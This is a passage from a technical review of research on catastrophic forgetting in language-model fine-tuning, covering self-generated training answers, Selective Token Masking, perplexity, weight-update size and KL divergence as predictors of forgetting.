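Mistral 7B is a clearer exception. Wu and colleagues write that their conclusion holds for this model too. Their raw scores support this for MATH, where BWT was −26.1% with the ground truth and −0.3% with Self-Output, but not for MBPP, where it was +4.9% with the ground truth and −0.9% with Self-Output. On MBPP, then, the surprising answers did no damage on average. Gemma 2 9B also improved on its non-target tasks, by 4.7%, after ordinary training on the MBPP ground truth.

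In all four combinations in the table, training on the ground-truth answers lowered the score even on the target task. *Know When You're Wrong*, a 2026 paper on model confidence, reports a similar drop. Qwen3-4B fell from 92.5% to 83.1% on GSM8K after training on GSM8K's original solutions, but rose to 94.6% after training on solutions it had generated itself. If training on arithmetic solutions makes a model worse at arithmetic, new skills displacing old ones can't be the only cause. The model may have copied a way of answering that suits it badly.

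### Answers from other models

Wu and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on MBPP answers generated by GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama itself. They plotted each set's perplexity, as measured by Llama, against BWT. The sets with low perplexity generally caused little forgetting, while the ground-truth answers had high perplexity and caused the most forgetting.

This plot is useful because it includes predictable text that Llama did not write. If only a model's own answers were safe to train on, low-perplexity answers from GPT-4o should do as much damage as human-written ones. But the plot has few points, and the most extreme one, the human-written ground truth, is also the only one that didn't come from a chat model. Chat models lay out and explain their answers in similar ways, and that similarity could produce the same pattern even if perplexity had no effect.

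In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) found a related correlation on a much larger scale. They trained over 1,000 models from 12 base models, most of them on 1,000 examples from one of ten datasets. Datasets with lower perplexity under the base model tended to produce larger average gains across 12 benchmarks. Perplexity predicted those gains better than the length of the examples or their similarity in topic to the benchmarks did.

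Average gains reflect both learning and forgetting, though. These base models had not been trained to follow instructions before, so much of the improvement probably came from learning to do so. The ten datasets also differ in subject, format and quality, any of which could affect both perplexity and the results.

### Training on wrong answers

Self-Output keeps only correct answers, which might explain its success. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on self-generated MBPP answers that were all correct, 75% correct or all wrong. The table shows accuracy in percent.

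| Training answers | MBPP (target) | ARC | GSM8K | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.3 | 78.2 | 72.6 | 20.6 |
| Ground truth | 57.9 | 59.1 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| Self-generated, all correct | 60.6 | 79.3 | 77.3 | 19.9 |
| Self-generated, 75% correct | 59.3 | 79.4 | 77.8 | 19.9 |
| Self-generated, all wrong | 56.1 | 80.2 | 77.0 | 18.8 |

Training on wrong answers preserved the non-target scores almost as well as training on correct ones, and far better than training on the ground truth, which was entirely correct. Accuracy therefore can't explain why self-generated answers cause less forgetting. It did seem to affect learning: the model trained on wrong answers solved 17 fewer of the 378 MBPP test problems than the one trained on correct answers. With Gemma 2 2B, accuracy made hardly any difference even on MBPP, although that experiment used less data.

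An MBPP answer counts as wrong if it fails any of the problem's tests, so a wrong answer may be a sensible program with one mistake and may share most of its tokens with a correct one. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports a similar result for learning, where reasoning written by stronger models could improve a model more than correct human solutions, even when that reasoning ended in the wrong answer.

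### What else differs besides perplexity

The Self-Output and ground-truth sets do not cover the same problems. Llama produced a correct answer to only 213 of the 374 MBPP problems, so the Self-Output set leaves out the 43% that were hardest for the model. Wu and colleagues report no run on the ground-truth answers to those 213 problems alone. Ren and colleagues did compare two sets of answers to the same 240 algebra problems, but they tested learning and not forgetting. Mistral scored 19.6% after training on rewritten answers and 17.4% after training on the originals, a small difference.

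The training answers also differ in length. In the correctness test, the ground-truth set had 75,464 training tokens and the all-correct set had 65,602. If the all-correct set had one answer for each of the 213 problems, it averaged about 300 tokens per problem, compared with about 200 for the ground truth. MBPP's reference answers are bare Python functions, while chat models often add explanations. A model trained on bare code may learn to skip its reasoning on other tasks. That would hurt its arithmetic, and Llama's score fell most on GSM8K.

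Problem selection can't explain every result of this kind. *InstructReplay* (2026) studied replay, the practice of mixing general instruction examples into fine-tuning to protect old abilities. With the same prompts, the model's own answers preserved general performance better on average than the dataset's answers, though the answers still differed in content and wording.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect a model's own answers to do little harm, and it doesn't depend on their perplexity. Suppose a model writes answers by sampling from its own probabilities and a program keeps all of them. Averaged over every possible answer y, the gradient of the log-probability is

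Σ p(y) × ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. At the start of training the individual gradients therefore cancel on average, like those of the random numbers discussed earlier, even if the model is very uncertain and each answer has a high perplexity. Self-Output only approximates this case, since it favours likely tokens and then selects correct answers with low perplexity. Still, a finding that self-generated answers are safe could reflect either their low perplexity or this cancellation.

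### When a model's own answers still cause forgetting

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that training a model on its own correct answers can still noticeably reduce its accuracy on other tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. On instruction-following, training on answers from the larger Llama 3.3 70B caused even more forgetting, but it also improved performance on the task more.

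Training differences may explain much of the disagreement between Chen and colleagues and Wu and colleagues. Chen and colleagues used a default learning rate of 10⁻⁴, five times the rate in Wu's main MBPP runs. Lowering the rate to 10⁻⁵ reduced forgetting, but the models also learned less, even with more passes through the data. Chen and colleagues also kept correct answers without selecting the least surprising ones.

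Forgetting fell substantially when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. This is hard to explain by perplexity alone, because the old answers' perplexity should fall during training anyway. The cancellation argument fits better, because once the weights have changed, the old answers are no longer a fair sample of what the model would write, so their gradients stop cancelling.

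### Spillover from a single surprising word

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied single words, which a dataset average can hide. They created 1,320 short texts, ranging from true facts to scrambled words, each containing one of 12 keywords such as "vermilion" or "ramen". For each text, they did a separate run of ordinary fine-tuning in which the text took one of the eight places in the batch for 20 consecutive steps.

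They then measured whether the keyword leaked into other sentences on the same theme. After learning a text that linked the colour vermilion with joy, for example, a model wrote that polluted water can be vermilion. Sun and colleagues call this priming and score it as the average, over a set of test sentences, of

probability of the keyword after training / probability before training

Of eight measurements taken before training, the keyword's probability in the new text best predicted priming, and it did better than the loss on the whole text. The pattern appeared in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. Dividing by the starting probability could exaggerate the effect for rare words, but the 110 texts for each keyword share the same test sentences and starting probabilities, so comparisons between texts with the same keyword avoid this problem.

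Priming appeared mainly when the keyword had a probability below about 0.001 (a perplexity above 1,000). The length of the gradient at the model's output cannot explain this threshold, because the gradient is already close to its maximum length at a probability of 0.01. A less probable word may need more steps before the model learns it, so that the changes add up. Sun and colleagues tested a related idea, that priming grows with memorisation of the text. It did in PaLM-2 but not in Gemma or Llama, and they say the mechanism is still unknown.

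They also raised the keyword's probability on purpose by having another model rewrite the 48 texts that caused the most priming, so that related words came before the keyword. One text claimed that ripe bananas are vermilion, and the rewritten version first calls them "a bright red-orange color". The rewrites made the keyword much less surprising, and the median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama. The models still learned the original texts.

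The rewriting result is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be, but the rewriting also added words and context. Some of the fall in priming could also be chance, since texts chosen for very high scores tend to score lower when tested again. Two other kinds of rewriting reduced priming less, which suggests that making the keyword more predictable contributed.

Priming is a narrower harm than the losses in the benchmark studies. It was much weaker when the test sentences were about a different theme, such as jobs instead of colours, whereas Llama 3 8B lost most of its arithmetic score after training on Python. Sun and colleagues also greatly reduced priming in PaLM-2 without making the model forget the new text. When they undid the largest 8% of the weight changes after training, the median priming score fell by 96%, and the model still predicted Wikipedia articles as well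 as before.

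## Does leaving out high-perplexity tokens prevent forgetting?

Rewriting an answer changes more than its perplexity, so comparing different answers can't show whether high-perplexity tokens cause forgetting. Wu and colleagues therefore also kept the reference answers unchanged and varied only which tokens the model trained on. Their method, Selective Token Masking (STM), leaves high-perplexity tokens out of training, and it prevented nearly all the forgetting in their main runs. Control experiments support their explanation that these tokens cause forgetting for Llama 3 8B, but much less clearly for Gemma 2 2B. A later study of translation found that masking made forgetting slightly worse in an 8-billion-parameter model.

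### How Selective Token Masking works

A single forward pass of the unmodified model over the questions and reference answers gives the perplexity of every answer token. Fine-tuning then runs as usual, but with the tokens above a threshold masked. The standard threshold of 2.5, which corresponds to a token probability of 40%, masked 23.8% of the tokens for Gemma 2 2B and 22.2% for Llama 3 8B.

Suppose a reference answer begins "Denote the roots by a and b", with one token per word and these invented probabilities:

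| Token | Probability | Perplexity | Token loss | In the training loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denote | 0.02 | 50 | 3.91 | no |
| the | 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.36 | yes |
| roots | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.22 | yes |
| by | 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | yes |
| a | 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 | no |
| and | 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.11 | yes |
| b | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.05 | yes |

Masking two of the seven tokens removes 81% of the total loss and lowers the average loss from 1.09 to 0.29. The masked "a" stays in the model's context, which makes "b" easy to predict. Training makes the continuation "and b" more likely after "a", but does not directly train the model to produce "a".

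Because the text stays the same, differences in wording, correctness or choice of problems can't explain the result. But the masked tokens may share another property besides high perplexity, such as appearing where an author chooses a notation or method.

STM also takes much less compute to prepare than Self-Output, which requires 32 answers to each problem. For Llama on MBPP, STM took 4.5 minutes of GPU time, Rephrase took 36.8 minutes and Self-Output took 16.8 hours. On MATH, STM took 7 minutes and Self-Output took at least two days. STM also keeps all 374 MBPP problems, including those the model can't solve.

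### The main results

The table compares ordinary training on the reference answers with STM at the standard threshold. As before, BWT refers to the non-target tasks and TI to the target task.

| Model and training set | BWT, ordinary | BWT, STM | TI, ordinary | TI, STM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | −38.2% | +0.4% | −21.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | −36.7% | −2.9% | −22.8% | +7.8% |
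| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | −34.7% | −0.2% | −2.2% | +3.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | −14.1% | −0.3% | −17.8% | +6.4% |

STM removed at least 92% of the forgetting in every row. It also avoided the drop in target scores that ordinary training caused, although its gains were modest. After STM training, Llama solved seven more of the 378 MBPP test problems than before, and its MATH score rose from 31.4% to 33.4%. Self-Output produced larger target gains than STM in three of the four cases.

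An average near zero can hide changes that cancel out. After STM training on MBPP, Gemma's MATH score rose 6.0% and its GSM8K score fell 3.5%, relative to its scores before training. For Llama on MBPP, the BWT calculated from Wu and colleagues' raw scores is +1.9% instead of the reported −0.2%, but this discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

They also trained Llama with STM on two tasks in sequence, first MATH and then MBPP. During the second round, the model's MATH score fell only from 33.4% to 33.2%, and its GSM8K score from 76.9% to 76.4%. They report no matching run without masking, so the experiment shows that a model trained with STM can keep its earlier gains through a second round, but not how much damage STM prevented.

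### Masking other tokens instead

If STM works only because the model trains on fewer tokens, masking other tokens should work as well. Wu and colleagues tested this by masking a random 25% of the MBPP tokens and, separately, the 25% with the lowest perplexity.

| Tokens masked | Gemma 2 2B: BWT | Gemma 2 2B: TI | Llama 3 8B: BWT | Llama 3 8B: TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −38.2% | −21.8% | −34.7% | −2.2% |
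| Highest perplexity (STM) | +0.4% | 0.0% | −0.2% | +3.2% |
| Random | −8.6% | −15.6% | −40.4% | −9.8% |
| Lowest perplexity | −7.9% | −18.7% | −33.0% | −14.7% |

These three Llama masking results should be compared with −34.7% for ordinary training, so random masking made the forgetting only slightly worse. The paper's appendix table instead puts them above a figure of −14.1%, which would make random masking seem to nearly triple the forgetting. The table labels everything MBPP, but −14.1% is the MATH result.

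For Llama, masking prevented forgetting only when it removed the surprising tokens, so training on fewer tokens can't explain STM's success on this model. This is the paper's best evidence that surprising tokens contribute to forgetting.

Gemma's results are harder to explain. Random masking removed about three quarters of the forgetting, even though it left about three quarters of the surprising tokens in place. Masking the most predictable tokens worked just as well. But the model probably assigned those tokens probabilities close to 1, so they contributed almost nothing to the gradient, and leaving them out should have made little difference to training.

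Gemma's loss of 38.2% may be unstable, and small changes to the training run might avoid most of it. Repeated runs could test this, but the table gives only one figure for each condition. In these results, only 8 or 9 points of Gemma's 39-point improvement in BWT depend on masking high-perplexity tokens in particular. The choice of tokens mattered more for its target score, which stayed level under STM but fell by 15.6% under random masking.

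### How many tokens have to go

Wu and colleagues also tried other thresholds with Gemma on MBPP.

| Perplexity threshold | Masks tokens with a probability below | Share of tokens masked | BWT | TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | – | 0% | −38.2% | −21.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 6.3% | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| 25 | 0.04 | 12.3% | −2.5% | −8.8% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 15.1% | −0.7% | −10.4% |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 23.8% | +0.4% | 0.0% |
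| 1.5 | 0.67 | 26.1% | −0.3% | −0.5% |

Masking the most surprising 6.3% of tokens was enough to prevent nearly all the forgetting. But random masking also helped this model considerably, so the threshold sweep is weak evidence that those particular tokens caused the damage. The target score recovered only at a much lower threshold.

On MATH, masking only the extreme tokens helped Gemma far less. Ordinary training had cut its GSM8K score from 58.5% to 19.0%. Masking the 2.5% of tokens with a perplexity above 1,000 raised the score only to 24.9%. Masking the 9.3% above 25 raised it to 49.7%, and using the standard threshold raised it to 55.4%. This fits the earlier gradient calculation, since removing only the most extreme tokens leaves many gradients that are almost as large.

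The threshold applies to the trained model's own perplexities, and using a larger model's perplexities instead worked less well. When tokens were masked for Gemma 2 2B based on Gemma 2 9B's perplexities, BWT on MBPP was −3.8% and the target score fell by 7.3%. After training on MATH, the smaller model scored 42.0% on GSM8K with the larger model's mask and 55.4% with its own. Wu and colleagues suggest that some tokens have low perplexity for the larger model but high perplexity for the smaller one, so the larger model's mask doesn't remove them.

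Another selection rule gave much worse results. A model was first trained on all the tokens, then trained again only on those that had become more predictable in the first run. On MATH, this masked 39.2% of Gemma's tokens, more than STM did, but Gemma then scored only 1.1% on GSM8K and 6.0% on ARC, so masking many tokens doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. Tokens that were surprising at first have the most room to become predictable, so this rule probably keeps many of the tokens that STM removes. Masking tokens above a perplexity of 100 as well raised the scores only to 9.1% on GSM8K and 14.4% on ARC.

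The ARC score of 6.0% suggests that some of the measured forgetting is a failure to answer in the required format. ARC is multiple choice, usually with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores 6% must often fail to give an answer the scoring program can read. Format may also explain why Mistral 7B's GSM8K score fell from 31.7% to exactly zero after ordinary training on MATH. The GSM8K scoring program looks for a number after four hash signs, whereas MATH's reference solutions put the final answer in a box. Mistral may have learned to box its answers and still been able to do some of the arithmetic. With STM it scored 45.4%, and part of that gain over its original score could also come from a change in format.

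### Other models and other data

STM raised OLMo 2 7B's BWT on MBPP from −9.1% with ordinary training to −0.5%. Gemma 2 9B did not forget with ordinary training, which improved its non-target tasks by an average of 4.7%. STM reduced that gain to 2.6% but nearly doubled the gain on the target task, from 7.1% to 13.5%. High-perplexity tokens made up 20.8% of this model's training data, so their presence alone did not cause forgetting.

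The training method also affected how much damage the high-perplexity tokens did. Wu and colleagues trained Llama on the unmasked MBPP answers with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. BWT was only −1.9%, compared with −34.7% with LoRA, though the target score fell by 8.0%. In full-weight training of Gemma 2 2B, STM reduced forgetting from about 30% to 0.1%, but the target score was still 8.8% below its starting point.

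The damage didn't extend to every ability. Ordinary MBPP training raised Gemma 2 2B's score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, from 57.6% to 60.2%, and STM raised it to 61.9%. Llama's IFEval score fell from 73.7% to 68.8% with ordinary training and stayed at 73.8% with STM. Gemma continued to refuse more than 98% of harmful requests with either method.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (Scholz, Thulke and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for a version of STM, tested on about a million sentence pairs per run. This version masks a fixed share of tokens, 25% in the runs below, instead of using a fixed threshold. "General score" is the average over eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. COMET is an automatic measure of translation quality.

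| Model and language paired with English | General score: original | General score: ordinary | General score: STM | COMET: original | COMET: ordinary | COMET: STM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Spanish | 44.9 | 37.9 | 42.0 | 81.3 | 86.2 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Arabic | 44.9 | 36.8 | 41.3 | 75.8 | 84.3 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish | 66.8 | 55.8 | 53.0 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | 66.8 | 58.5 | 56.0 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 86.2 |

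With the 1-billion-parameter model, masking prevented more than half of the forgetting but also reduced learning. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it reduced learning and made forgetting slightly worse. At least half of the extra forgetting was on one reading-comprehension benchmark, DROP, but masking didn't reduce overall forgetting on the other seven benchmarks either.

Model size may not be the cause of this reversal. Scholz and colleagues also trained the small model to translate in one direction and the large one in both, used different data sources, and only slightly adjusted the settings they had chosen on the small model. They point out that any of these changes could be responsible. The result still shows that STM's success on short Python programs and competition mathematics doesn't carry over to every task.

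Their version also used more compute. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took about 127 GPU-hours with STM and 68 without it. Wu and colleagues could prepare their masks in minutes partly because their datasets were small.

Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested no model above 10 billion parameters and no tasks in medicine, finance or tool use. They add that they did not study how perplexity changes as tasks get harder, which matters because harder tasks may contain more surprising tokens that the model needs to learn.

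### Improving without the surprising tokens

In math solutions, STM masks some of the tokens the solution depends on. Wu and colleagues sorted the high-perplexity tokens in MATH answers into numbers, symbols and words. Many numbers in the reference solutions had high perplexity. Far fewer did in the models' own solutions, even though both sets of solutions had nearly the same mix of numbers, symbols and words. STM also masks symbols used in the calculations. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B still improved on MATH without training on these tokens.

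The models may have improved by becoming more reliable at steps they already tended to get right. Nearly all the tokens left after masking were already the model's first choice, because a token with a probability above 0.5 always is and one between 0.4 and 0.5 usually is. Making these tokens more likely can still help when a model samples its answers. If a solution needs ten such tokens in a row, the model produces all ten only 0.6% of the time when each has a probability of 0.6, but 35% of the time when each has a probability of 0.9.

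The masked numbers and symbols also remain in the model's input, so it learns how a good solution continues after them. Because all predictions use the same weights, training on the remaining tokens can also make a masked token more likely.

Reinforcing a model's existing preferences could make its answers more repetitive. To check this, Wu and colleagues had Llama answer 100 MATH questions four times each, before and after MBPP training at a very low learning rate. They measured the overlap between the four answers with self-BLEU, which is higher when answers are more alike. Self-BLEU rose from 20.5 to 40.3 with ordinary training and to 40.8 with STM, so masking added almost nothing to the loss of variety.

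If STM mainly strengthens what a model already tends to do, it should fail when the right answer consists of tokens that the model's earlier training did not make likely. This happened when Prashant and colleagues used STM to train Qwen3-4B on biographies of invented authors, and the model learned almost nothing.

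## What do loss curves and the size of weight updates show?

Wu and colleagues argue that STM works because training on predictable tokens keeps the loss low, which leads to smaller changes to the weights and so leaves other abilities intact. They support this with loss curves and measurements of the weight updates. The curves are weak evidence, because much of the gap between them exists before training starts. The measurements are more informative. Surprising text usually changed the weights more, but updates of similar size did very different amounts of damage. Other researchers have found that changes in a model's outputs can predict forgetting better than changes in its weights, although a later test found a weaker relationship.

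### Loss curves

When Llama 3 8B was trained on MBPP, its training loss and validation loss (the loss on examples kept out of training) were both much lower with Self-Output answers and STM than with the ground truth, and its accuracy on the test problems was higher. Gemma 2 2B's curves had the same pattern, and its accuracy and validation loss levelled off earlier on the easier text.

The Self-Output loss curve is lower partly because it starts lower. Before training, Llama's average perplexity was 4.83 on the ground truth and 1.16 on the Self-Output answers, which corresponds to losses of roughly 1.57 and 0.15 per token. The Self-Output curve therefore starts at about a tenth of the height of the ground-truth curve.

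STM lowers the loss curve by leaving high-perplexity tokens out of the average. With a perplexity threshold of 2.5, every remaining token starts with a loss of at most 0.92, the natural logarithm of 2.5. Masking the other tokens does not make them easier for the model to predict.

The validation curves have a similar problem. Wu and colleagues also generated Self-Output answers for their 90 validation problems, so these curves apparently measure losses on different text. A fair comparison would test all three trained models on the same complete answers. Tracking their loss on arithmetic or science questions would be even more useful, because a rise there is forgetting as Prashant and colleagues use the term. The accuracy curves avoid the problem because they use the same test for every model, but they measure learning, not forgetting.

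A low loss doesn't guarantee small weight updates, because Adam enlarges the steps when gradients are small. The loss also levels off earlier on low-perplexity text, which may matter more. If training stops once the validation loss stops falling, runs on this text are shorter, and a shorter run usually changes the weights less.

### The size of the updates

Wu and colleagues measured the size of the LoRA update ΔW by its L2 norm, which normally means the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The table lists these norms next to the forgetting figures for MBPP from the main comparison.

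| Training answers | Llama 3 8B: L2 norm | Llama 3 8B: BWT | Gemma 2 2B: L2 norm | Gemma 2 2B: BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 17.75 | −34.7% | 5.69 | −38.2% |
| Rephrase | 7.31 | −5.3% | 5.78 | −3.2% |
| Self-Output | 6.53 | +3.1% | 4.03 | −8.1% |
| Ground truth with STM | 0.55 | −0.2% | 0.45 | +0.4% |

For Llama, training on the ground truth produced the largest weight update and by far the most forgetting, as the explanation predicts. But Self-Output changed the weights 12 times as much as STM without causing more forgetting.

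Gemma's results fit this pattern less well. Training on Rephrase answers changed its weights slightly more than training on the ground truth did, but its performance on the non-target tasks fell by only 3.2% instead of 38.2%. Self-Output changed the weights less than Rephrase but caused somewhat more forgetting. Across these three kinds of answer, the size of Gemma's update was not a useful guide to how much it forgot.

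STM's updates are also smaller than the gradients alone would explain. Llama's update was 32 times smaller with STM than with the full ground truth, even though Adam should undo most of the effect of smaller gradients. Perhaps the gradients from the remaining tokens largely cancelled out, or the models had trained for different numbers of steps.

### The number of directions

Two updates can have the same norm and still change a model in very different ways. Singular value decomposition separates them by splitting a matrix into simple parts:

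ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction in the layer's input, v, and adds to one direction in its output, u. The singular value σ is the strength of that part. The directions v are perpendicular to one another, and so are the directions u. The squared norm of the update is the sum of the squared singular values.

Suppose one update has singular values of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and another has four of 0.5. Both have a norm of 1, but the first changes how the layer responds to a single input direction and the second changes four. Effective rank counts the singular values above a threshold, so with a threshold of 0.1, the first update has an effective rank of 1 and the second has 4.

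Wu and colleagues applied this to Llama 3 8B after 164 training steps on MBPP, with the same settings for each kind of answer. In each of layers 17 to 32, they examined the matrix that produces the attention mechanism's output. Training on the ground truth gave larger singular values and a higher effective rank than training on the self-generated answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that surprising text requires changes along more independent directions, which disturbs more of what the model already does.

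Part of this result could come from the size of the updates alone. With a fixed threshold, scaling up an update can raise its effective rank without adding directions. For example, an update with singular values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 has an effective rank of 2 at a threshold of 0.1, and tripling the update raises its effective rank to 3. Setting the threshold as a fraction of the largest singular value would avoid this. The analysis also covers only one model, one dataset and one type of matrix, and it doesn't test whether higher-rank updates cause more forgetting.

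### Updates of the same size

A more direct test is to train on all the ground-truth tokens while keeping the update small. Wu and colleagues did this for Llama on MBPP with three standard methods. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Weight decay pulls the trained weights slightly towards zero at every step, which with LoRA pulls the model back towards the original. A KL penalty raises the loss when the model's predictions move away from those of the original model.

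| Training on MBPP ground truth | L2 norm | BWT | TI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout 0.05, no weight decay | 0.75 | −9.2% | −9.8% |
| Dropout 0.3, weight decay 0.2 | 0.71 | −3.5% | −8.0% |
| Dropout 0.3, weight decay 0.5 | 0.54 | −11.2% | +2.9% |
| KL penalty, coefficient 0.00001 | 0 | −0.2% | +2.2% |
| STM | 0.55 | +1.9% | +3.1% |

The third row is the closest match to STM. The two updates were almost equal in size, but the model trained on all the tokens lost 11.2% on its non-target tasks, while the model trained with STM gained 1.9%. Wu and colleagues chose the dropout and weight-decay rows from a sweep of many settings, partly because they performed well, so the comparison isn't biased against these methods. With some other settings in the sweep, the model scored higher than the original on MATH but lower on MBPP.

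So the choice of training tokens seems to matter even when updates are the same size. Size may also matter, since all three of these small updates caused much less forgetting than the ground-truth update of 17.75 in the earlier table. But among the three, the smallest update caused the most forgetting.

The run with dropout of 0.05 and no weight decay has a norm of 0.75, about 24 times smaller than the 17.75 for ordinary training. Such weak regularization is unlikely to have caused that difference. The two runs probably differed in some other way, such as their length or learning rate, or the two tables may measure the norm differently. If 0.75 is typical of ordinary training under STM's settings, masking reduced the norm only from 0.75 to 0.55, and the 32-fold gap between 17.75 and 0.55 mostly has another cause.

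The row for the KL penalty is even stranger because it lists a norm of zero. An untrained model has that norm, since LoRA starts with one of its thin matrices set to zero, but a coefficient of 0.00001 should be too weak to prevent training. If the model did not change, its 2.2% gain on MBPP is noise from the test, equal to about five of the 378 problems. STM's gain of 3.1% is only two problems more, so it could be mostly noise too. The 13-point gap in BWT between STM and the closest match is much harder to explain as noise, although each row apparently comes from a single run.

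### Changes in the model's outputs

Two models can have very different weights and give nearly the same answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measure of change that predicts forgetting, and the best one they found compares outputs. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one, averaged over prompts from the new task:

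KL = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

Here p(y) is the original model's probability for answer y and q(y) is the fine-tuned model's. Suppose the original model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. If training changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the KL is 0.02. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.51, and at 0.999 and 0.001 it is 2.76. The KL rises steeply when training nearly eliminates an answer that the original model often gave.

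Most of the evidence comes from a very small network with three layers. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing. They then trained it only on the digits, to tell even numbers from odd ones, and measured how much it forgot about the clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so there were many correct ways to answer, as there usually are in language tasks.

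With SFT, the training labels were an arbitrary choice among the correct ones, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. With reinforcement learning, the network could learn any correct label. Across hundreds of runs with each method, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL. The table gives R² for each measure, which is the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explains.

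| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Outputs: KL, as defined above | 0.96 |
| Outputs: KL with the two models swapped | 0.93 |
| Outputs: total variation (half the summed absolute differences) | 0.80 |
| Outputs: L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Weights: summed absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Weights: L2 norm weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weights: largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Activations: summed absolute changes | 0.52 |
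| Activations: L2 distance | 0.55 |

The weight measures predicted forgetting to some extent, but much less well than KL. Large changes in the weights sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes caused a lot. The L2 distance between outputs did no better than the best weight measures, so the choice of formula matters too. The measures tested did not include the plain L2 norm that Wu and colleagues used. Strict rank did not help predict forgetting, because every method produced full-rank updates. Unlike effective rank, strict rank counts even tiny singular values.

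A correlation across runs can be misleading, because longer or more aggressive training increases both forgetting and almost every measure of change. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore also built training labels that were always correct and kept the KL as low as possible. These labels preserve the original network's relative probabilities for the correct answers. SFT on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the labels mattered more than the algorithm. This is close to the perplexity explanation, since the best labels were those to which the original network already assigned high probability.

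They also trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. KL predicted forgetting in these experiments with an R² of 0.71. Reinforcement learning caused little forgetting, while SFT caused much more at the same accuracy on the new task. The SFT answers for mathematics and chemistry came from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, so they were probably less familiar to Qwen than its own answers. The table comparing KL with weight changes covers only the small network, so it doesn't show whether KL is also the better predictor in language models.

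### Later tests of KL

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship. They measured KL for two language models trained in three ways on each of three tasks. The correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. Reinforcement learning again had the lowest KL and the least forgetting, but of the two kinds of SFT, the one with higher KL did not reliably cause more forgetting. For example, on general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points with a KL of 39.3 after training on its own answers, but 28.9 points with a KL of 48.4 after training on a larger model's answers.

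Comparisons between tasks were even less reliable. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points with a KL of 3.0 after training on its own general-knowledge answers, but lost 0.9 points with a KL of 34.9 after reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles. KL adds up over the tokens of an answer, so long answers probably account for some of the difference in KL.

Penalising KL doesn't reliably prevent forgetting either. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained models on news-style passages and biomedical documents. Scores in instruction-following, mathematics and coding fell about as much when they added a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning as when they didn't. Their own method, which uses KL as its main training objective, preserved these abilities much better. It trains a model to predict a sentence without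 context the way the original model predicts it when given the preceding sentences. On one set of documents, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's scores by nearly 15 points in instruction-following and over 25 in mathematics, while this method kept both drops below 5 points. But its KL compares predictions made with different amounts of context, so this result doesn't test the measure that Shenfeld and colleagues used.

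There is a theoretical reason to expect mixed results. What matters for an old task is how much the outputs change on that task, while the KL in these experiments comes from the new one. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound for the old task:

change in average score ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

B is the largest possible score, H is the length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL per token on the old task. For 200-token answers with a maximum score of 1, a D of 0.0001 limits the drop in score to 0.1, or ten percentage points. A D of 0.01 raises that limit to 1, the entire score, so the guarantee is useful only for very small changes. Low KL on the new task protects performance on the old task only if the new data resembles the old. For example, a model could keep its outputs on Python problems almost unchanged and still answer arithmetic questions differently.

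### Changes inside the model

Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning changed a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute from a text. They compared which random Wikipedia paragraphs the model represented as similar before and after fine-tuning, where a score of 1 means that the similarities did not change. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, although the two fine-tuned models were about equally accurate on the new task.

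*Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* (ICML 2026) reports a similar result. Limiting the influence of the least likely tokens reduced forgetting by 11.54% compared with ordinary SFT, and the representations drifted less. The training data stayed the same, so this result links surprising tokens to internal change more directly than the weight norms do. It still doesn't show that the drift caused the forgetting, since clipping could have reduced both separately.

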